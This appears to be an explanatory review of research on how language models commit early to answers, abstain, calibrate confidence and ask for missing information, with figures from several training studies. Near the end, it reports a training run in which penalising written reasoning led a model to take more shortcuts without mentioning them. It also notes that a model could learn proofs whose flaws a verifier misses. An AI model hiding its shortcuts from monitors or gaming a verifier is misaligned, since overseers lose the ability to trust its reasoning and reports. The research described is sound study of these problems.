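During a consultation, a doctor must repeatedly decide whether to revise a diagnosis, ask for more information or stop. Script concordance tests measure skill at revising a diagnosis. The test-taker reads about a patient and a possible diagnosis, then judges how much a new finding should raise or lower the likelihood of that diagnosis. A panel of experts provides the standard for scoring. Handler and colleagues cite a 2025 study by McCoy and colleagues in which these tests revealed weaknesses that models' multiple-choice accuracy had hidden.

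Models can also revise their answers well when new evidence is decisive. Wang, Yang and Guo (2026), in *Stepwise Diagnostic Evaluation of Chinese Large Language Models*, gave four models 56 real cases in stages. Half of the patients had chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a common lung condition, and half had relapsing polychondritis, a rare autoimmune disease. The models listed three likely diagnoses from the medical history, then gave a final diagnosis after seeing the examination and test results.

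On the rare disease, DeepSeek-V3's correct diagnoses rose from 9 of 28 cases (32%) to 20 (71%), and Doubao 1.5's rose from 10 to 22. DeepSeek-V3 therefore corrected at least 11 of its 19 wrong first assessments, which is hard to reconcile with a strong tendency to stick to an early diagnosis. Some of the remaining errors look like premature closure, since the models neglected negative findings that should have ruled a diagnosis out. However, the prompt instructed the models to list alternatives and stated that more results would follow, so they never had to decide whether to wait.

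In ordinary conversation, models often answer before the user has finished explaining what they want. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) simulates users who reveal what they want over several messages. Models scored an average of 30.9 when they first attempted a full answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when they held off until the last fifth. They also relied too much on their own earlier wrong attempts, which bloated their later answers.

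Part of that gap may have other causes. The comparison pools all the models, and a weaker model may both answer sooner and solve fewer problems even if answering early does no harm. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) uses a more direct test. Each task lacks a known number of facts, and the researchers reject any answer the model gives before it has asked that many questions. The model still chooses what to ask, so the test can help show whether it fails by stopping too soon or by asking the wrong things. As the paper acknowledges, rejecting an answer also alerts the model that it lacks information, and a real user may not realise that it does.

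Waiting for more information can also lead a model away from a correct answer. *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis* (2026) cites earlier work in which models formed assumptions too early, as well as work in which they abandoned a correct early assessment because of a later suggestion. A fair test needs cases where the first impression is right and the later suggestion is wrong, because a test with only misleading first impressions would reward a model for changing its answer every time.

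### What happens to "I don't know" during training

Comparisons between finished models suggest that reasoning models seldom admit ignorance. Tu and colleagues counted the factual questions that each model left without a usable answer:

| Family | Ordinary model | Trained on R1's reasoning | Trained with reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion parameters | 1,136 | 102 | 103 |
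| Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 2,492 | 76 | 63 |
| DeepSeek | 480 (V3) | – | 81 (R1) |

Most of the extra answers were probably wrong. At 32 billion parameters, the model trained on R1's reasoning attempted about 2,400 more questions than the ordinary one. It answered 17% correctly on the questions that both attempted. Even if it was as accurate on the extra questions, which is an optimistic assumption, about 2,000 of those answers would have been wrong.

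But these figures are weak evidence about the effect of the reward. In both Qwen2.5 families, the model trained to imitate R1's responses already shows nearly all of the change, and the reinforcement-learning model barely differs from it. A model might stop saying "I don't know" because the reasoning it imitates nearly always ends in an answer. DeepSeek-V3 and R1 also differ in more than the outcome reward.

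The same problem affects the most quoted result from *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025). The benchmark combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer definitively. One example is how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 milligrams per kilogram, without the dog's weight. Others are mathematics and science problems with everything before the final sentence deleted. Unlike removing the correct option, this takes away information the model needs. A response counted as abstention if it held back from a direct answer, for instance by expressing uncertainty or pointing out what was missing.

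Abstention was 24% lower on average in two reasoning models, R1-Distill-Llama-70B and s1.1, than in the ordinary models they were built from. It also dropped in mathematics and science, the subjects of their reasoning training. Both models had learned from written examples of reasoning rather than from an outcome reward, so the result shows that imitating a reasoning model can reduce abstention. R1's own reward could have contributed through the examples, but this comparison can't show whether it did.

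Kirichenko and colleagues tested Tülu 3, whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. The first two stages taught it to follow instructions and to write responses that people prefer, and abstention mostly improved. Abstention got worse after the third stage, which used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) on mathematics and on instructions that a program can check. This comparison isolates the stage that used the reward, but only in one family of models. On questions with missing context, abstention fell most sharply in the first stage, before any outcome reward was used.

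### The same models before and after outcome training

*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) provides the clearest test of the reward's effect. The researchers trained four models with PPO on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems and compared their refusals before and after. Every question came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model did not know the answer. All the problems had answers, so this reply never earned a reward.

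After training, all four models refused less often on all three sets of unanswerable questions. On flawed mathematics problems written by people, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 30% to 8%, and the other three models ended at 1% or below.

One of the paper's examples shows the kind of answer that replaced the refusals. In the original problem, someone writes the consecutive positive integers starting from 1 on a blackboard and erases one, which leaves an average of 35 7/17. The altered version omits the starting number. The trained model assumed that there were 18 integers and answered 37. Erasing 37 from the integers 27 to 44 does leave the stated average, but so does erasing 7 from the integers 1 to 69, and the altered problem gives no reason to prefer either answer.

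Shi and colleagues then repeated the training with 10% of the problems replaced by unanswerable ones, on which only "I don't know" earned the reward:

| Model | Refusals after ordinary training | Refusals with 10% unanswerable problems | Accuracy on GSM8K, ordinary → with unanswerable problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 81% | 90% → 88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% | 90% → 85% |
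| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 79% | 83% → 79% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% | 80% → 80% |

Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't destroy the ability to abstain, and whether a model learns to abstain depends on whether training ever rewards it for doing so. The smallest model needed a larger share of unanswerable problems in training, and refused about 90% of unanswerable questions when that share was 30%.

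Part of the fall in refusals may be a change of wording. Shi and colleagues counted a refusal only if the model put the exact phrase "I don't know" in its final answer box, so a model that wrote "not enough information" there would have counted as answering. After the mixed training, three of the models also refused between 70% and 99% of unanswerable factual questions, but that set contains no answerable questions, so the result can't show whether they would refuse those too. The lower accuracy on GSM8K suggests that the models may also have become somewhat more cautious on solvable problems.

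In *Abstain-R1*, Zhai, Liang and Kang also want models to say what information is missing. If a model said only "I don't know", the dog's owner would not know to weigh the dog.

### Reasoning towards an answer that isn't there

Even without further training, reasoning can lead a model to answer when it shouldn't. Kirichenko and colleagues let s1.1 use between 512 and 4,096 tokens of reasoning. More reasoning made it more accurate on answerable mathematics problems, but no better at abstaining on one set of altered problems and worse at it on another. R1-Distill showed the same trend, while results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed.

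The reasoning often contained doubts that were missing from the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly finds that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems, but their answers don't reflect this. In such cases, asking the model to think for longer may not help, because it has already detected that the problem is unsolvable.

*Free Energy Heuristics* (Bogdan, 2026) tested the effect of reasoning in an experiment with preregistered hypotheses and thresholds. Seven models answered 45 questions under five instructions, which ranged from replying at once to reasoning in about 15 steps or without a limit. Each combination ran five times, giving 7,875 responses. On 31 of the questions, the correct choice was "cannot be determined". The other 14 were arithmetic and probability questions with definite answers.

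| Instruction | Correct choice of "cannot be determined" |
|---|---|
| Answer directly | 77.1% |
| Up to 3 steps | 66.5% |
| About 7 steps | 64.7% |
| About 15 steps | 64.4% |
| Step by step, no limit | 62.1% |

Most of the loss in accuracy on the undeterminable questions came with the first few steps. Accuracy on the 14 other questions changed by less than two points. After adjusting for differences between models and questions, Bogdan estimates that reasoning lowered accuracy on the undeterminable questions by 17.3 points (95% credible interval 7.7 to 25.5).

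The effect was strong in three Qwen2.5 models. Reasoning also appeared to do harm in GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but neither result was conclusive by itself. The result for Mistral-7B was inconclusive too, and reasoning helped Phi-3.5, the smallest model. When Bogdan allowed the effect of reasoning to vary between questions, the probability that it was harmful overall fell to 93.5%, just below the registered threshold of 95%. The experiment varied only the prompt, so it can't show the effect of training.

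The scoring raises a larger doubt, because 20 of the 31 questions are forecasts. One example from the pool asks whether experiments will confirm a fifth fundamental force by 2035, with "yes", "no" and "cannot be determined" as the options. Nobody can know the answer, but "no" is a sensible prediction, and a model that reaches it by reasoning hasn't necessarily closed prematurely. The control questions don't resolve this, because "cannot be determined" is never the correct answer to any of them. The control results would be the same if reasoning simply made models prefer their best guess to admitting ignorance.

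"Cannot be determined" can be a premature conclusion. Hosseini and colleagues asked models whether a person prefers one item to another when the stated preferences link the two only through other items. For example, someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to D also prefers A to D. GPT-5.2 and OSS-120B often stopped searching too soon and declared the items incomparable, so they did well on the questions with no answer and poorly on those with one. If the test had contained only unanswerable questions, their incomplete search would have looked like caution.

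## Which changes to training or use reduce premature closure?

Rewards for accurate confidence can greatly reduce overconfidence, and rewards for abstaining or asking questions make a model less likely to answer without enough information. Models trained this way usually give fewer correct answers or use more tokens. Early commitment is harder to correct with a reward, because neither the final answer nor the stated confidence shows when the model settled on an answer. After training, users can recover some of the lost accuracy by sampling several independent attempts.

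### Rewarding accurate confidence

Under an outcome reward, a model loses nothing by stating 95% confidence in a guess. *Beyond Binary Rewards* tests a method called RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model writes its reasoning, then an answer and a confidence, and earns

reward = correct − (confidence − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

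| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward if right 60% of the time | Average reward if right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 | 0.78 |
| 95% | 1.00 | −0.90 | 0.24 | 0.90 |

A model does best by stating its true chance of being right, so one that is right 60% of the time should state 60%. If it states its true chance p, its average reward is p². This rises with p, so the model still gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

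Some penalties for inaccurate confidence lack this property. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer with a 50% chance of being right, given with 50% confidence, would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. The model would do better by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence, which would earn 0.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions whose answers require facts from two paragraphs. They had deleted one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions. RLCR's calibration error was 0.03, compared with 0.37 for an outcome reward, and its accuracy was almost the same (62.1% and 63.0%). On six other sets of questions, RLCR reduced the calibration error from 0.46 to 0.21, a large improvement, but the error is still high for a user who has to rely on the model's stated confidence.

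The model trained on outcomes was a weak baseline. It was wrong on 37% of the questions, its calibration error was also 0.37, and its confidence did not separate right answers from wrong ones (AUC 0.50), so it must have stated nearly 100% confidence almost every time. Its training had also never included stating a confidence. With a separate classifier trained to judge that model's answers, calibration error fell to 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 on the other sets. Most of the benefit is therefore available without changing the reward, though this requires running a second model of the same size.

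RLCR's responses averaged 249 tokens, compared with 92 for the ordinary model, mainly because RLCR also wrote an analysis of its own uncertainty. Telling it to skip the analysis cut the average to 113 tokens and raised its calibration error to 0.09. Asking the ordinary model to write such an analysis lowered its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34, so the reward improved calibration far more than the prompt did.

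RLCR addresses overconfidence. A model that fixes its answer in the first sentence and accurately reports 60% confidence gets the same average reward as one that deliberates first and accurately reports the same confidence. RLCR's effect on early stopping depends on how hard the question is. If more reasoning raises the chance of a right answer from 80% to 87%, the average outcome reward rises by 0.07 and the average RLCR reward by 0.12. If the chance rises from 10% to 17%, the outcome reward still rises by 0.07, but the RLCR reward rises by only 0.02. With a length penalty, RLCR could therefore encourage a model to stop reasoning sooner on hard questions, although GRPO's rescaling of rewards within each group would weaken this effect.

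### Separating the answer from the confidence

Ma and colleagues argue that a combined reward sets accuracy against calibration. Their proof, which holds accuracy fixed, compares the update that would most improve accuracy with the one that would most improve calibration:

alignment = −(change in calibration loss as confidence rises) × Cov(correctness, confidence)

If a model is overconfident but tends to be more confident when it is right, the bracketed term and the covariance are both positive. The alignment is then negative, so a small step towards accuracy is also a step away from calibration. This doesn't prove that the two can't improve together, because higher accuracy itself reduces overconfidence.

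Training with RLCR can reinforce failed reasoning because GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. If a group contains two wrong rollouts, one stating 10% confidence and the other 90%, RLCR gives them rewards of −0.01 and −0.81, so their advantages are +1 and −1. Training then reinforces the first rollout's failed reasoning along with its low confidence. With an outcome reward, both would receive 0 and the model would learn nothing from either.

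Ma and colleagues' remedy is decoupled calibration policy optimization, or DCPO. The model writes its reasoning and answer, then a marker, then its confidence. The tokens before the marker get an advantage based only on correctness. The confidence tokens get a separate one, based on the reward

−|confidence − target|

The target is a weighted average of the rollout's own result and the share of rollouts in its group that were correct. With equal weights and six of eight rollouts correct, the target is 87.5% for a right answer and 37.5% for a wrong one.

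The table shows averages over five sets of mathematics problems for Qwen3-8B, with every model stating its confidence.

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | 0.435 |
| GRPO with an outcome reward | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |
| DCPO without the separation | 57.3% | 0.258 |

DCPO's accuracy also matches the 60.4% that the GRPO model reached when it did not have to state its confidence. DCPO's calibration error was 0.128, much lower than GRPO's 0.372. This is a better comparison than the one Ma and colleagues emphasise, which is with the untrained model's error of 0.435. Removing the separation doubled DCPO's calibration error and lowered its accuracy by 3.5 points, which is the most direct evidence that the separation matters.

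RLCR's loss of accuracy is smaller than Ma and colleagues suggest. They compare RLCR with GRPO's 60.4%, but when both models had to state a confidence, RLCR was only 0.9 points behind. It trailed GRPO by 7.2 and 4.2 points on the two AIME sets and led by 1.6 to 3.0 points on the three easier ones. That would fit the problem with shared credit, since groups with many wrong rollouts are most common on hard questions.

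DCPO's reward is flawed because it uses the absolute gap instead of the squared gap. In the group with six correct rollouts out of eight, a model that can't tell which ones are right earns −0.19 on average if it states the accurate 75% every time, but −0.13 if it states 87.5%. The reward therefore favours overconfidence on questions the model usually gets right and, by the same reasoning, underconfidence on those it usually gets wrong.

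Fan and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with the same methods and did not reproduce DCPO's advantage in calibration. On seven sets of mathematics problems, DCPO had a calibration error of 0.217, compared with 0.199 for GRPO and 0.159 for RLCR, although it was the most accurate of the three. The absolute gap may be part of the reason, but the two teams' training runs also differed in other ways.

Fan and colleagues propose a method called CREDO, which does not have the model write a number at all. They reserve two tokens, one for high confidence and one for low, and calculate

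confidence = P(high) / (P(high) + P(low))

If the model gives the two tokens probabilities of 6% and 2%, its confidence is 75%. Because this number comes directly from the model's probabilities, the researchers can train it by ordinary regression on the squared gap between the confidence and the result. They also give more weight to answers where the two disagree. In one training run on mathematics, CREDO reached a calibration error of 0.094 and an accuracy of 75.3%, compared with an accuracy of 72.1% without the extra weight.

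CREDO's confidence is also more useful for users who want answers only above a chosen confidence level. Written confidences cluster so tightly that the GRPO model had only 21 possible cut-offs in mathematics, compared with 372 for CREDO. When each model answered only the 80% of questions on which it was most confident, CREDO was right on 96.2% of them and GRPO on 91.5%. Part of that difference comes from CREDO's higher overall accuracy.

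*RL-ARC* (2026) adds the confidence that a model states during its reasoning to the confidence it states in its answer. *Prospective Hindsight* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) has the model predict whether each attempt succeeded before the attempt is marked, then doubles the weight of attempts where the prediction was wrong. It has no separate reward for calibration. On science questions, 34.2% of the answers that the model expected to be right were wrong after ordinary training, compared with 23.9% under this method. But giving extra weight to every failed attempt brought the figure down to 25.0%, so the model's predictions added little. They seem to have helped more on tool-use tasks, where the figure was 33.6%, compared with 39.3% for extra weight on failures and 40.7% for ordinary training.

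### Rewarding "I don't know"

Developers can train a model to withhold doubtful answers, rather than have it give a confidence score and leave the user to decide what to do with them. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues' formula implies that, with these rewards, the model should answer only when it is more than 50% likely to be right.

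Wei and colleagues compared this with a two-valued reward, which gives −1 for both abstentions and wrong answers. They trained two models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other sets, with and without retrieved documents. The table shows averages over the four sets.

| Model and setting | Right answers, two-valued → three-valued | Wrong answers, two-valued → three-valued | Abstentions with the three-valued reward |
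|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, with documents | 52.2% → 44.4% | 47.7% → 18.8% | 36.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, with documents | 47.9% → 37.6% | 50.1% → 14.6% | 47.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, without documents | 36.7% → 31.0% | 63.3% → 20.5% | 48.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, without documents | 28.6% → 18.6% | 70.6% → 12.9% | 68.5% |

The three-valued reward removed far more wrong answers than right ones, but the loss of right answers was still substantial. Qwen without documents gave about a third fewer right answers. Llama with documents did better on CRAG itself, where its right answers fell from 60.3% to 56.6% and its wrong answers fell from 39.5% to 19.4%.

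A perfectly calibrated model would also lose some right answers under this reward, because it would abstain whenever its chance of success was below 50%. Whether it abstains too much depends on how harmful a wrong answer is. Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining:

| Reward for abstaining | Confidence needed to answer | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
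| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

They conclude that a reward of 0.5 encourages excessive abstention. That is true if a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, since the net score is 34.7 per hundred questions, compared with 37.2 for a reward of 0. If a wrong answer does three times as much harm, the more cautious model scores better, at 3.1 compared with −1.6.

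Training a model on examples of abstention can make it abstain far too often. Wei and colleagues tested R-Tuning, which fine-tunes a model to write "I don't know" on questions that it got wrong in all 256 attempts. On the GSM8K mathematics problems, which are unlike the training questions, the R-Tuning model abstained on 91.3% and solved 2.4%, while the model trained with the three-valued reward abstained on 2.7% and solved 84.6%. The reward may work better here because it penalises abstention whenever another rollout in the group is correct, so the model gets feedback when it is too cautious.

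### Rewarding a question

Abstaining is a poor response when the user could easily supply what is missing. In *Pause or Fabricate?*, Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained four small Qwen models to ask for missing information. In one example, a woman earns $3 an hour on weekdays and twice that at weekends, and works five hours each weekday. The task is to calculate her weekly earnings, but her weekend hours are missing. The original model stated that it needed them, assumed four hours a day, and answered $123. The trained model asked for them, was told she works three hours a day, and answered $111.

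Their method, GRIL, uses equal numbers of complete problems and problems with one numerical fact removed. If the model reports that information is missing, the training program supplies the missing fact and lets the model continue. If the model tries to solve an incomplete problem, the program tells it to try again. The reward falls with each wasted turn:

| Problem | What the model does | Reward |
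|---|---|---|
| Incomplete | Asks at once, then solves the problem | 0.3 + 0.7 = 1 |
| Incomplete | Answers, gets told to try again, asks, then solves it | 0.15 + 0.7 = 0.85 |
| Incomplete | Never asks | 0 |
| Complete | Solves it | 1 |
| Complete | Asks needlessly, then solves it | 1 − 2 = −1 |

In the published version, Qiu and colleagues argue that this makes asking the best action whenever information is missing, but their argument assumes the model knows something is missing. Suppose the model is unsure but would solve either kind of problem once it had the facts. Asking first instead of answering first gains 0.15 if the problem is incomplete and loses 2 if it is complete, so asking first is worthwhile only when the model is at least 93% sure that something is missing. A developer would probably want a much lower threshold for a patient with unexplained tremors.

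The trained models seem to ask few needless questions. On a test with equal numbers of complete and incomplete problems, Qwen2.5-1.5B recognised 86.1% of the incomplete ones, up from 41.9%, and asked a needless question on about 3.5% of the complete ones. The 3-billion-parameter model recognised 88.6% of the incomplete problems and asked needlessly on about 1.7% of the complete ones.

Qiu and colleagues also report that GRIL raised the smaller model's recognition of incomplete school mathematics problems from 4.6% to 90.8%. A sentence in the prompt warning that information might be missing raised it to 45.7% without the training. For the larger model, which has 3 billion parameters, recognition rose from 28.0% to 81.5% with the warning and to 88.0% with GRIL. GRIL's advantage over the warning was greater in that model's final answers. It solved 73.5% of the incomplete problems after GRIL,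 compared with 54.9% with the warning alone.

These problems are easier than a medical conversation, because each lacks exactly one fact and the training program always supplies it. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not directly measure the quality of the questions. A model could therefore learn to recognize that something is missing without learning what to ask. A patient who is told only that the information is insufficient may not know which symptom to describe.

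### Rewarding an honest check

Self-verification is meant to keep models from stopping before they find their own mistakes. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (DeepSeek, November 2025) describes a model that writes a mathematical proof and then assesses it. A second model, the verifier, grades the proof, and the reward depends on the quality of the proof and the accuracy of the first model's assessment.

Suppose the proof counts for three quarters of the reward and the model's assessment of it for one quarter. A flawed proof that the model declares sound might earn 0. The same proof would earn 0.25 if the model correctly identified the flaw, and a sound proof with an accurate assessment would earn 1. The model gains something by finding its mistake and much more by correcting it before it finishes. An outcome reward gives no credit for finding the mistake. Grading the proof also prevents a correct result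 with faulty reasoning from earning full marks.

The method depends on the verifier's accuracy. A model could learn to write proofs with flaws that the verifier misses, and the verifier can also flag sound steps as faulty. DeepSeek therefore added another check on whether the faults the verifier reported were real. The method may be hard to extend to most medical and factual questions, because their answers can't be checked line by line like a proof.

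Penalising a chain of thought for signs of early commitment, such as naming an answer in its first sentence, could teach a model to hide those signs while still committing early. Google's report "Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely" (October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google cites this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

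A penalty on early answers could also lead the model to leave its answer out of the opening sentences while still holding to it. The chain of thought would then appear less committed to one answer but reveal less. Progressive confidence shaping scores forced answers rather than wording, but it too can reward text that temporarily hides an answer.

### Rewarding several answers

A more direct way to keep alternatives open is to have the model include them in its answer. Puri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to give three diagnoses for each case in a single response, rewarding it with one point for each acceptable diagnosis. In a variant, the model also states its confidence in each diagnosis. For an underweight patient with a fever who was coughing up blood, it listed tuberculosis at 40%, and pneumonia and bronchitis at 30% each.

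With this training, 79% of the model's diagnoses were acceptable, compared with 67% when the researchers only prompted the model trained on single diagnoses to list three. One response with three diagnoses also used fewer tokens than three separate samples (677 compared with 1,191). But the first diagnosis on the list was right in 42% of cases, compared with 50% for the model trained to give only one.

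In programming, the model trained to give a list did not lose accuracy on its first answer. Its first program was correct 49% of the time, compared with 29% for the model trained to write only one. In medicine, a doctor deciding which tests to order may prefer the model with the better list, but a patient who will act on the first answer needs the model that gets it right more often.

A list of three diagnoses is only indirect evidence against early commitment, because the model could settle on tuberculosis immediately and add two others to fill the list. Researchers could test this by making the model answer at points throughout its chain of thought and checking whether later findings change the order of the list or the confidence in each diagnosis.

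### Changing how a finished model works

Wang and colleagues tried to reduce underthinking without further training by penalizing switches between thoughts. During the first 600 tokens of each line of reasoning, they subtracted 3 from the model's score for words such as "alternatively". This divides the odds of such a word by about 20, so a word with a 10% chance drops to about 0.6%. They chose the penalty's size and duration on older AIME problems, then tested it on the 2024 AIME with 32 attempts per problem.

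| Model | Accuracy, without → with penalty | Switching words per response |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 38.3% → 44.1% | 16.1 → 13.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 61.4% → 64.1% | 8.2 → 4.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.8% → 74.8% | 13.8 → 5.7 |

Accuracy rose for all three models, but the largest gain came with the smallest reduction in switching words, so the penalty may help in some way other than reducing switches. A model can also change approach without writing "alternatively", so using fewer penalised words doesn't show that it stayed with each idea for longer. Staying longer is also a mistake when the idea is bad, as when a model starts the 41 puzzle with 10×5 and needs to abandon it.

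Sampling several independent attempts is a better way to address early commitment, because a fresh attempt does not start from the first attempt's answer. On the same problems, taking the most common answer from four attempts raised R1's accuracy from 73.9% to 79.3%, using about four times the compute. Using 16 attempts raised it only to 79.7%. Adding the thought-switching penalty to four attempts raised accuracy from 79.3% to 81.3% for R1 and from 43.7% to 51.4% for QwQ.

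More attempts can't supply a missing fact, and they help little when every attempt makes the same mistake. When attempts disagree, a user can treat the disagreement as a warning, even if the majority answer is wrong.

Wang and colleagues also tried taking the shortest of the four responses. For R1, this scored 81.4%, slightly better than taking the majority answer. It works when wrong attempts tend to be long, as they are on AIME problems. On a question with an obvious but wrong answer, it would select the attempt that closed soonest.

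When a model is trained to state its confidence accurately, its answers from several attempts can be weighted by confidence and put to a vote. If one attempt gives answer A with 90% confidence and two give B with 30% and 40%, a simple majority chooses B, but the weighted vote chooses A by 0.9 to 0.7. *Beyond Binary Rewards* reports that this weighted vote was more accurate than a simple majority across seven sets of questions. The benefit depends on the training, because a model that states nearly 100% every time would give every vote almost the same weight.

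Prompts are the easiest remedy to apply, but their effects are the least predictable. Telling a model that information may be missing helped the small Qwen models a lot, and the safety prompts that Handler and colleagues tried reduced false answers when no option was correct. Instructions to think harder have worked less well, and budget forcing, for example, helps only in some cases. When Wang and colleagues told R1 to complete every idea and not give up halfway, its accuracy fell slightly, from 73.8% to 72.4%. However, the same prompt also asked for brief responses, which partly conflicted with the instruction to persist.
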